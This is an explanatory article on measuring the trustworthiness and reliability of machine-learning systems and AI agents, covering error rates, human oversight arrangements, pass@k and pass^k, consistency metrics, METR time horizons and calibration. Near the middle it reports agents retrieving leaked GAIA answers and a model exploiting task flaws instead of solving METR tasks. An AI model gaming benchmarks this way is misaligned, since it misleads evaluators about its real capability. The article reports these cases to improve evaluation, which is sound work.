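# Measuring the trustworthiness of machine-learning systems, with and without a person in the loop

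## Trust, trustworthiness and the three roles a person can have

A machine-learning system is software whose behaviour comes from fitting a statistical model to a large set of examples. The model then classifies, predicts or acts on new cases. Hospitals use such systems to read scans, and banks use them to assess loan applications. Measuring a system's trustworthiness means quantifying the properties that would justify depending on it: how often it gives the right answer, whether it still does so when conditions change, whether its mistakes fall more heavily on some groups than on others, and how often it does something dangerous.

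Testing a machine-learning system differs from testing conventional software. *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024), a report from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, gives the example of a program that sorts numbers, where only one result is correct and any other means a bug. Engineers judge a machine-learning system by the share of its decisions that are correct, and accept that some will be wrong. The number and kind of errors therefore matter, as does whether anyone can catch them. The system may act alone, with nobody to catch its errors, or under the supervision of a person who can step in, or it may only advise a person who decides. A measure that describes a system well in one of these arrangements can be nearly useless in another.

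### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The standard definition of trust in this field comes from research on cockpits and control rooms. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal in an uncertain situation where they have something to lose. Reliance is the observable behaviour of following the system's output. The paper connects the two with a model from social psychology in which beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. Workload and the operator's confidence in their own skill, among other factors, also affect whether trust leads to reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the system that would justify trust,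 whether or not anyone trusts it.

Suppose a clinic installs software that very accurately detects signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. One doctor doubts it because she has had bad experiences with earlier products, so trustworthiness is high but trust is low. On night shifts, with sixty films waiting and no colleague to ask, she follows its output anyway, so her reliance is high although her trust is still low. After some months of good results, she comes to trust it. Then the clinic replaces its X-ray machine, the new images differ from those in the training data, and the error rate triples without anyone noticing. Trust is now high but trustworthiness is low. A colleague trusts the software just as much but seldom relies on it, because it takes two minutes to load.

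There are real examples of most of these cases. Lee and See recount how the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. They contrast this with operators in some paper mills who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. These two failures are usually called misuse and disuse. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study of students choosing between human experts and AI systems, describes reliance without much trust. One student thought AI was "terrible at math", and another, stuck at two in the morning, had no other option. The students trusted the experts more but used the AI more, largely because it was available and anonymous. Making such a system more accurate would not necessarily change how much they rely on it.

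*Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) adopts the widely held philosophical view that trust is reliance "plus some extra factor". Philosophers disagree about which machines, if any, can appropriately be trusted in this sense. Lee and See's definition avoids that dispute and suits measurement better, because it treats what people feel, what they do and what the system is like as three separate quantities.

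### Warranted and unwarranted trust

More trust is not always better, and the definition in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) shows why. A person trusts a system when they believe it will uphold a particular contract in a particular context, and accept being vulnerable to what it does. The vulnerability has to be real, as it is for a loan officer who uses an automated credit score and can lose money if the score is wrong. A contract here is any stated expectation about behaviour, legal or informal. For the X-ray software, it might be to miss no more than one in ten cases of tuberculosis among adults X-rayed on the clinic's own machine. The system is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it is capable of keeping it. Judging whether a system deserves trust therefore requires saying what it is trusted to do and where.

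Trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (Miller, 2022) lays out four combinations. Trust is warranted if the system is trustworthy and unwarranted if it is not, while distrust is warranted if the system is untrustworthy and unwarranted if it is trustworthy. The causal condition is stricter than these combinations suggest, because trust in a trustworthy system can still be unwarranted. A doctor who trusts X-ray software because its screens look professional has unwarranted trust even if the software is excellent, since she would still trust it if its quality collapsed.

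Miller therefore proposes varying the system's quality on purpose, for instance by adding random noise to a classifier, and checking whether people's trust falls when the quality does. A study that finds a new explanation raises trust shows little if nobody knows how much trust the system deserved. Miller adds that people's answers to trust questionnaires often don't match their behavior. Researchers therefore also look for appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes as following a system's advice when it is correct and not when it is incorrect.

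Jacovi, Miller and colleagues also show that an average score can hide what a person could do with a system. For example, a classifier that chooses between two answers and is right half the time does no better than chance. But if an explanation reveals that it is usually right about one group of cases and usually wrong about another, a user can tell which outputs to follow, even though the classifier acting alone is still right only half the time.

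### What counts as trustworthiness

Most official lists of trustworthy properties overlap. The one that American organisations cite most often is the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the part of the framework that sets out the list, names seven characteristics. A trustworthy system is:

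- valid and reliable, so that it does its intended job and goes on doing it;
- safe;
- secure and resilient, against attacks as well as mishaps;
- accountable and transparent;
- explainable and interpretable, so that people can learn how and why it produced an output;
- privacy-enhanced;
- fair, with harmful bias managed.

NIST treats the first of these as the base on which the others rest. It also warns that improving one can weaken another (techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy when data are scarce) and that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". Choosing the metrics and pass marks still requires human judgement. On 9 December 2026, NIST released a draft successor, the SI ("super intelligence") Risk Management Framework 2.0 (NIST, 2026).

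The European Commission's guidelines also have seven requirements but divide the subject differently, and they include human oversight and the well-being of society and the environment. An international technical specification that *Update Opacity* (2026) quotes defines trustworthiness more briefly, as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way". *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two conferences on AI ethics and fairness, found a tension between those who base trustworthiness on being able to see how a system works and those who base it on demonstrated reliability, even if the system's inner workings are opaque.

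Demonstrated reliability is a good starting point for measurement, and it consists mostly of four properties. Reliability is doing the required task correctly and repeatedly under stated conditions. Robustness is maintaining performance when inputs, surroundings or users change, or when someone attacks the system. Bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats groups of people. Safe functioning means working without endangering life, health, property or the environment. An outsider can measure all four by counting outcomes. Accountability can't be measured in the same way, because it depends on who answers for the outputs, which is a fact about an organisation. Privacy and explainability have their own metrics, but a system can protect its data and explain its outputs clearly while giving wrong answers.

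### Counting right and wrong answers

An evaluator scores an output by comparing it with the ground truth, which is the answer taken as correct. The international definition of accuracy that NIST uses reflects this by referring to closeness to true values or "the values accepted as being true". For tuberculosis, the accepted answer often comes from a laboratory culture of the patient's sputum, which takes weeks and misses some cases. Where no such test exists, researchers may use the majority opinion of several specialists. If 2% of the accepted answers are wrong, a flawless system will have a measured error rate of 2%.

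Suppose the clinic tests its software on 1,000 films, and cultures later show tuberculosis in 100 of the patients. "Positive" here means only that the software flagged the film.

| | Tuberculosis present (100) | Tuberculosis absent (900) |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags the film | 90 true positives | 45 false positives |
| Software passes the film | 10 false negatives | 855 true negatives |

The error rate is the share of all outputs that are wrong, which is 55 out of 1,000, or 5.5%. The false negative rate is the share of ill patients whom the software misses, which is 10 out of 100, or 10%. The false positive rate is the share of healthy patients whom it flags, which is 45 out of 900, or 5%. Lowering one of these last two rates usually raises the other. The software computes a suspicion score for each film, and staff choose the cut-off above which it raises a flag. A lower cut-off means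 fewer missed patients but more false alarms.

The overall error rate can be very misleading when the condition is rare. If the same software were used on 10,000 people, of whom 100 had tuberculosis, and its false negative and false positive rates stayed the same, it would find 90 of the 100 and raise 495 false alarms. Only about 15% of its flags would be right, compared with two thirds at the clinic. Yet its overall error rate would fall slightly, to just over 5%, and a program that labelled every film healthy would have an error rate of 1%.

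Each of these rates comes from a sample, and another thousand patients would have given slightly different figures. For a rate *p* measured on *n* independent cases, the usual approximate margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). In about 95 of 100 such tests, the true rate will lie within this margin of the measured rate. For the clinic's error rate the margin is 1.4 percentage points, giving a range from 4.1% to 6.9%. For the false negative rate *n* is only 100, because only ill patients can be missed, and the margin grows to 5.9 points. The software may be missing anywhere from one ill patient in 25 to one in six, so the test does not show whether it meets a contract to miss no more than one in ten. Halving the margin takes four times as many ill patients. The formula accounts only for sampling variation, not for faulty ground truth or a new X-ray machine.

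### Acting alone, supervised, advising

The X-ray software could work in any of the three arrangements. The table of errors would be the same in each, but the consequences of those errors would differ.

In a screening van with no doctor on board, the software acts alone, meaning that its output takes effect without a person checking it. It sends the people it flags for a sputum test and everyone else home. The unit of measurement is the system as installed, including the X-ray machine and the cut-off. A stand-alone score, which is obtained without people taking part, describes what will happen as well as any test can. Errors affect patients directly. Ten of the hundred ill people go home untreated, and 45 healthy people take a test they did not need.

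In a large hospital, the software might instead issue reports by itself while a radiologist monitors them and can stop or reverse any of them. This is the supervised arrangement, and the unit to measure is the system plus its supervisor. The radiologist catches some errors, but the rest reach patients, and the radiologist may well be blamed for them. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* were supervisors in this sense, and a test of the navigation system alone could not have shown whether they would notice its failure.

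In the advising arrangement, the software marks suspicious areas on the film and a doctor makes the diagnosis. Levene and colleagues describe medical systems of this kind, which offer an opinion that a human expert confirms or rejects, and note that the expert can use information the system lacks, such as the patient's records. The unit of assessment is now the final human decision. An error by the software does no harm if the doctor overrules it, but if she adopts it, she is responsible for it, though the patient still bears the consequences.

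Regulators and engineers often say "human in the loop" when a person must approve each output, and "human on the loop" when a person oversees a system that runs by itself. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency lists both kinds of control in its framework for bank examiners (OCC, 2026). Usage is loose, however, and Levene and colleagues apply "human in the loop" to varying degrees of human involvement.

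A little arithmetic shows how far a stand-alone score can be from joint performance, the quality of the result that person and system produce together. Let *e* be the software's error rate, *c* the share of its wrong outputs that the person corrects, and *s* the share of its right outputs that the person spoils by overruling them. When each case has only two possible answers, the joint error rate is

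*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*s*.

With the clinic's 5.5%, a doctor who corrects 40% of the wrong outputs and spoils 1% of the right ones lowers the error rate to 4.2%. If she spoils 3% instead, the rate rises to 6.1%, which is worse for patients than using the software alone. Right outputs far outnumber wrong ones, so even a small tendency to overrule them adds many errors, and it adds more as the software improves. Testing the software by itself measures *e* but not *c* or *s*. For an advising system, the doctor's decisions also need to be compared with those she would have made unaided.

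The formula can also show that a person's role is only nominal. A doctor who has twenty seconds per film and approves whatever the software proposes is nominally taking its advice, but her *c* and *s* are both close to zero. The joint error rate is therefore about *e*, and the software is in effect acting alone.

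## Reliability: success repeated over many runs

The clinic's test counted each film once. One pass is enough for software that always gives the same output for the same film, but many newer systems don't. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, writes by choosing one fragment of text after another, usually with some randomness. An AI agent is such a model connected to tools, so that it can search the web, run code or change a booking. A small early difference can lead it to take different actions, and an agent that handles the same refund request five times may get it right only three times. Average accuracy doesn't show this variation, because a score of 80% could come from an agent that always completes the same four fifths of its tasks or from one that sometimes fails at each of them.

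Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that average accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, measures only capability. They say a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence from the exact configuration in use. A count of failures also needs a denominator. Their example is the 479 disengagements that four self-driving car companies reported in California between December 2017 and November 2019. A disengagement is a moment when a car leaves autonomous mode. Ranking the companies by total disengagements gives a different order from ranking them by disengagements per mile. For an agent, the denominator might be hours of work or tool calls, but organisations rarely record these.

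### At least once, or every time

Two measures with confusingly similar names describe repeated attempts at a task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^k = *p*^*k*.

A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks a flight correctly 70% of the time. Its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (pass@3) is about 97%, and its chance of succeeding in all three (pass^3) is 34.3%.

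An evaluator doesn't know *p* and has to estimate both measures from *n* runs, of which *c* succeeded. The usual method is to consider every group of *k* runs out of the *n*. If C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, the estimate of pass^k is C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), the share of groups in which every run succeeded. The estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), which *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes as unbiased, meaning right on average over many evaluations.

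A pass^*k* estimate from a single evaluation can still be far off. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents, calculates a pass^8 of 2.2% for an agent with 8 successes in 10 runs and interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row will be well served. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8^8, or about 17%. The same formula would have given 20% after nine successes and 100% after ten, and its results average 17% only over many such 10-run evaluations. Raising the observed success rate to the power *k* gives steadier estimates, but they are too high on average. With either method, the number of runs should be much larger than *k*. Yet many papers report only pass@1, too often from a single run, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026).

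Some benchmarks award points instead of a simple pass or fail, so evaluators must also choose a pass mark. *Claw-Eval* (2026) set it at 0.75 and checked how other pass marks would affect the ranking of models by pass^3. The ranking hardly changed between 0.70 and 0.80 (a rank correlation of at least 0.89), but at 0.90 the correlation fell to 0.74.

### Two systems with the same accuracy

Suppose system A always solves eight out of ten tasks and never solves the other two, while system B solves each of the ten 80% of the time.

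| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@5 | 0.80 | 0.9997 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.36 |

Outcome consistency, in the last row, is the average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)². The formula comes from the variance of a result that is either 0 or 1, which is *p*(1 − *p*) and is largest, at 0.25, when *p* is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the quotient from 1 gives (2*p* − 1)². A task scores 1 if its result never varies and 0 if it succeeds in half of its runs. System B's score of 0.36 means that two runs of the same task agree 68% of the time.

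A and B are the two extremes. For an average accuracy *a*, pass^k can range from *a*^*k*, when all tasks have the same success rate, to *a*, when each task either always succeeds or never does.

Which system is better depends on what people do with the output. B suits a programmer who can ask for five versions of a piece of code, test them and keep one that works. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* recommends pass@k where a person can select the best output, and pass^k for agents that operate without a person in the loop. The programmer benefits from having several versions only because he or she can recognise a good one. A doctor who receives five conflicting readings of an X-ray, and has no other evidence, has gained little. If the system acts alone, A is easier to manage than B, which may fail at any task on any day. A's owner can find the two tasks it never solves and give them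 to someone else.

A scores 1.00 for consistency even though it fails two tasks on every run, and a system that failed every task on every run would also score 1.00. Reports therefore have to give accuracy alongside consistency. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by sorting tasks into those an agent solved on every run, on some runs and on none. A would have eight tasks in the first group and two in the last, while B, given enough runs, would have all ten in the middle group.

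### Twelve metrics, fifteen models

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest application of these ideas so far. The Princeton University group surveyed how aviation, nuclear power, car making and other safety-critical industries treat reliability, and derived twelve metrics in four dimensions. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

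| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome; mix of actions; order of actions; resources used |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail, when data formats change, and when users reword instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and Brier score, which compare the agent's stated confidence with its results |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a violation; severity of the violations that occur |

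Two of the consistency metrics concern the trajectory, the series of actions an agent takes. The first compares how often each type of action occurs in each pair of runs, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. The second compares the order of actions by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's series into the other's, dividing by the length of the longer series, and subtracting the result from 1. For example, an agent might read a file, edit it and run a test the first time, but run the test before reading and editing the second time. The mix of actions is identical, so it scores 1. The order scores only 0.33, because turning one series of three actions into the other takes two changes. An agent whose actions vary between runs is harder to audit, even when it always reaches the right result.

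Resource consistency measures how much a system's use of resources such as money, time and calls to other software varies across runs. For each resource, the evaluator divides the standard deviation across runs by the mean. The score is *e* raised to minus the average of these ratios. An average ratio of 0.2 gives a score of 0.82, and an average ratio of 1 gives 0.37. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a data-analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens (fragments of text) on one run and 50,000 on an identical request. Its owner would struggle to set a budget even if the answers were good.

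The group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The 165 questions from GAIA require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and people typically answer over 90% of them correctly. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and an agent succeeds only if the booking database ends up in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the main results use only the 26 verified ones. The group planned five runs of each task. Where possible, it set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding in parallel computation and changing loads on the servers.

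Outcome consistency was modest throughout. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run but often in a different order, and their resource use varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to attempt a task.

Most models coped well with failing tools and changed data formats, but some lost much of their accuracy when the same instruction was reworded. Recent models' stated confidence matched their average success more closely, but on GAIA it was no better at distinguishing the tasks an agent would complete from those it would fail. Violations of safety rules became rarer, and the most common kind on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund.

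The paper's main finding is that two years of rising accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages results over both benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 agents, while overall reliability, the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The scales account for part of this difference, because a weak agent gets credit for failing consistently and its robustness is scored against its own low baseline. Reliability scores therefore start high and have little room to rise.

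The individual metrics are more informative. On the 26 airline tasks, accuracy rose from 60.3% in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* to 79.5% in Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, equivalent to solving five more tasks. Outcome consistency rose from 0.795 to 0.829, about as much as it would if one task's results went from mixed to unanimous. With so few tasks, a change that small may be due to chance.

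Some of the scores also clearly reflect consistent failure. In Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a small model from early 2024 has an accuracy of 20.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.761, not far below GPT-5.2. In the GAIA results in Princeton's *Benchmark*, the least accurate agent is right 12.9% of the time and the most accurate 79.2%, yet both have an outcome consistency of 0.84.

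These figures use a corrected formula. In the preprint, the group estimated each task's variance with a method meant for inferring the variance of a wider population from a small sample, which made it too large by a factor of *K*/(*K* − 1) for *K* runs. As a result, every task with mixed results scored zero, and an agent that succeeded four times out of five got the same score as one that succeeded three times. Four readers noticed the error, and the final version uses (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the observed success rate, which gives 0.36 and 0.04 for those two cases. The new formula describes the runs that took place, but it somewhat overstates how consistent the agent will be in future. With five runs, a task on which the agent has an even chance of success will score 0.20 on average instead of zero, because some series come out lopsided by chance.

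The group also found that its agents had access to GAIA's answers. The correct answer was in a file the agent could open, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and some agents went directly to websites that hosted copies of the answers. The final version fixes all three problems. Such leaks can inflate consistency as well as accuracy, since an agent that finds the answers will tend to succeed every time.

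The study's two benchmarks also cover a small part of what agents do, and the group tested each with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. A language model judged the safety violations, and its judgements may be unreliable. The group also set the temperature to zero, which may make agents look steadier than they are in ordinary use.

A separate 2026 test of 18 models on routine business tasks, Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, found a similar pattern. The best performer, GPT-5.5, solved 52% of tasks in all five runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 36% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 33%, and most of the models ranked below DeepSeek scored below 20%. Toloka sells data to AI developers and designed the tasks itself, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to other workplaces.

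### Would enough capability make these measures redundant?

A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully express complete confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues therefore accept that perfect accuracy would bring reliability, but they call the argument for pursuing accuracy alone "practically vacuous" short of that limit. Agents still fail many realistic tasks, and researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as the old ones become easy. Two models with equal accuracy can also differ in reliability, as A and B do. One fails on a fixed set of tasks that engineers can identify and guard against, while the other fails on a different set each time.

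The range for pass^k given earlier shows when the objection holds. At 99% average accuracy, pass^5 must lie between 0.95 and 0.99, so a buyer can estimate it closely from accuracy alone. Over a hundred attempts, the range widens to between 0.37 and 0.99. Capability makes a separate measure of reliability unnecessary only when the error rate multiplied by the number of runs is well below one, and a busy customer-service agent may handle thousands of requests a day.

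Another objection is that consistency is not always desirable. People who use an agent for brainstorming want different ideas each time, and an agent that can try several routes may get past an obstacle that would stop a more rigid one. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and suggest that users give consistency metrics less weight or leave them out in such cases. The objection applies more to the trajectory metrics than to the outcome metric, because people usually want a task such as a refund request to succeed every time.

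A more basic difficulty is how to define reliability. Classical engineering defines it as the probability of working without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues do not think that definition can yet apply to agents, because an agent can meet almost any request, its surroundings keep changing, and people disagree about what counts as a failure. They offer their metrics as a working substitute while a proper theory develops. Pan and colleagues, who are reliability engineers, want evaluators to define failure and state the conditions from the start, even if the resulting claim is narrow. A narrow claim is more useful to a buyer. A company can act on "No wrong refund in 2,000 requests under last month's policy", provided its policy and software have not changed since.

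### How much reliability each arrangement needs

Rabanser and colleagues argue that systems should be more reliable the more autonomously they act. Someone who uses a coding assistant reviews its suggestions before they take effect, so an inconsistent suggestion is merely annoying. Rabanser and colleagues credit this review with the wide adoption of coding assistants despite their imperfect reliability. When a customer-service agent acts alone, its output takes effect without review, so every failure reaches a customer. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

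Over 1,000 requests, the 90% agent makes 100 errors. If it only advises, and the person corrects 80% of its errors without introducing new ones, the joint error formula from the previous section gives 20 remaining errors. If the agent acts alone, or the person approves everything, all 100 errors remain.

The pattern of failures also determines how much work the reviewer has. If all the errors occur on one kind of request, such as bookings with several passengers, a person can handle those requests and leave the rest to the agent. If the errors occur at random, someone has to check all 1,000 outputs to find the 100 bad ones, which may take longer than doing the work without the agent. For an advising system, outcome consistency therefore partly reflects how much checking the reviewer must do.

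Supervision falls between these cases, because the agent may take many actions before the supervisor steps in. If a job has 50 steps and each independently succeeds 99% of the time, the whole job succeeds only 61% of the time. The true figure may be higher or lower because steps often fail together, which is why Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying component reliabilities. A supervisor who can detect and reverse a bad step can keep it from ruining the job, so the agent's success rate alone can't predict the result.

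None of this sets a number for any particular use. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that testers set minimum scores before the runs begin and keep the metrics separate, so that a good score on one cannot make up for a bad score on another. It also recommends extra runs where results vary or mistakes are costly. Five runs are too few for an agent that will act alone, because an agent whose true success rate on a task is only 55% will succeed five times in a row about one time in twenty.

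### Task length at 50% and 80% success

All the measures so far depend on how hard the chosen tasks are. METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human completion time. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the time at which it is 80%. Both horizons measure task difficulty, not how long the agent can run.

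Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values taken from METR's data file in October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

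Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% shortens the horizon by a factor of four to ten. It can also change how models rank. Claude Opus 4.6 has almost twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, although the intervals overlap too much to tell which is ahead. The 80% column is more relevant to deciding how much work to hand over without review, but even there one task in five fails, which is twice the failure rate that Rabanser and colleagues consider unacceptable for a system acting alone.

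METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. If success falls off as a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, the curve through Claude Opus 4.6's two points reaches 99% at a task length of about 20 seconds, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's reaches it at about three minutes. A slight change in either curve's slope would change these estimates a great deal.

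A time horizon is an average over tasks, so it doesn't distinguish a system like A from one like B. METR found a mixture of the two patterns in GPT-5, whose 50% horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating a failed attempt would help only on the tasks with mixed results.

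The method is also running out of suitable tasks. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, and Metavert notes that only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people that long. When METR (2026) released the current version of the suite, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

Cheating also complicates measurement. Metavert reports that when METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model exploited flaws in the tasks instead of solving them as intended. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, about 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

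## Confidence: does the system know when it is likely to be wrong?

Accuracy and consistency summarize a system's performance over many tasks, but a user can't tell from them which individual outputs are wrong. Many systems also attach a confidence to each output, a number between 0 and 1 that should equal the probability that the output is correct. An agent that fails at random on one task in ten would be much easier to use if its confidence were low on the tasks it was about to fail, because a person could check only those.

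### Calibration, the Brier score and discrimination

Suppose a system answers 100 questions. On 50 of them its confidence is 0.9, and 40 of those answers are right. On the other 50 its confidence is 0.6, and 35 are right.

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. To compute the expected calibration error, an evaluator sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence and finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. For example, a system might state only two levels of confidence, 0.9 and 0.6, and be right 80% of the time at 0.9 and 70% of the time at 0.6. The gap is 0.10 in both bins, so the expected calibration error is also 0.10.

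The Brier score is the average squared difference between the system's confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer given with 0.9 confidence adds 0.01 to the total, and a wrong one adds 0.81. The average over the 100 answers is 0.195. A lower score is better, and a system whose confidence was always 0.5 would score 0.25.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The 75 right and 25 wrong answers form 1,875 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 600 of them and the two are tied in 925, so the AUROC is about 0.57. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect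 separation.

Changing the confidence values while keeping the same answers shows what each measure misses.

| Confidence on the two halves | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.195 | 0.57 |
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 and 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.57 |
| 0.09 and 0.06 | 0.675 | 0.642 | 0.57 |

A system that gets 75 of 100 answers right and always reports a confidence of 0.75 has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't help find the 25 wrong answers. The AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but it doesn't measure calibration. It depends only on the order of the confidence values, so dividing them all by ten leaves it unchanged.

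The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and its expected value is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true probability. But the score alone doesn't show which of the two is poor. It is the sum of a calibration term and *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the accuracy, minus a discrimination term. For the original system this is 0.01 + 0.1875 − 0.0025. The accuracy term is by far the largest, so a more accurate system can have a better Brier score even if its confidence is less informative.

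The calibration error also depends on the choice of bins. If the evaluator puts all 100 answers into one bin, overconfidence in one half cancels underconfidence in the other. The average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.75, so the measured error is zero. Bins with few answers can inflate the error by chance. If a perfectly calibrated system gives 50 answers at 0.9 confidence, its accuracy on them will differ from 90% by about three percentage points on average, and this difference counts as miscalibration. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that binned estimates are biased and highly sensitive to the choice of bins.

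A good average can also hide poor calibration on the cases that matter most. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) reports that the clinical classifiers it examined had much higher calibration error for the positive class than for the negative class, regardless of the number of bins.

### Acting alone: when to refuse

When a system acts alone, the operator can set a confidence threshold below which it stops or refuses. Coverage is the share of cases the system still handles, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. In the example, answering only the confident half of cases gives 50% coverage and cuts the error rate from 25% to 20%.

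The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) traces this analysis to work by El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010. If the system's confidence had ranked all 75 right answers above the wrong ones, the risk would have stayed at zero up to 75% coverage. With an AUROC of only 0.57, withholding half the answers lowers the risk by five points.

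A system that refuses everything makes no errors, so selective risk means little without coverage. Pan and colleagues argue that a system behaves reliably when it detects that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported and abstains or passes the case to a person. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which makes guessing the better strategy.

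The right threshold depends on the costs of errors and refusals. If a wrong refund costs a company $40 and a refusal costs $5, the agent should act only when its chance of error is below 12.5%. That corresponds to a confidence above 0.875 only if the confidence is calibrated. In the example, answers at 0.9 pass the threshold but are wrong 20% of the time, so they cost $8 each on average, more than a refusal. A company with enough past results can instead set the threshold from observed error rates, and then the confidence scores only need to rank answers by how likely they are to be wrong.

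To compare systems without choosing a threshold, researchers often use the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, found that this area gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. If the most confident answer is wrong, selective risk starts at 100% and stays high for some way along the curve. They propose dividing the errors among accepted answers by the number of all cases, including refused ones. At half coverage, for example, a selective risk of 20% becomes 10%. The area under the new curve is the average risk of an undetected failure. Using it substantially changed the ranking of 13 ways of computing confidence on five of six datasets.

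### Handing cases to a person

If a person is available, the system can hand over the cases it would otherwise refuse. Selective risk then describes only part of the outcome, because the person also makes mistakes. Let *v* be the coverage, *r* the selective risk and *h* the person's error rate on the cases they receive. The joint error rate is

*vr* + (1 − *v*)*h*.

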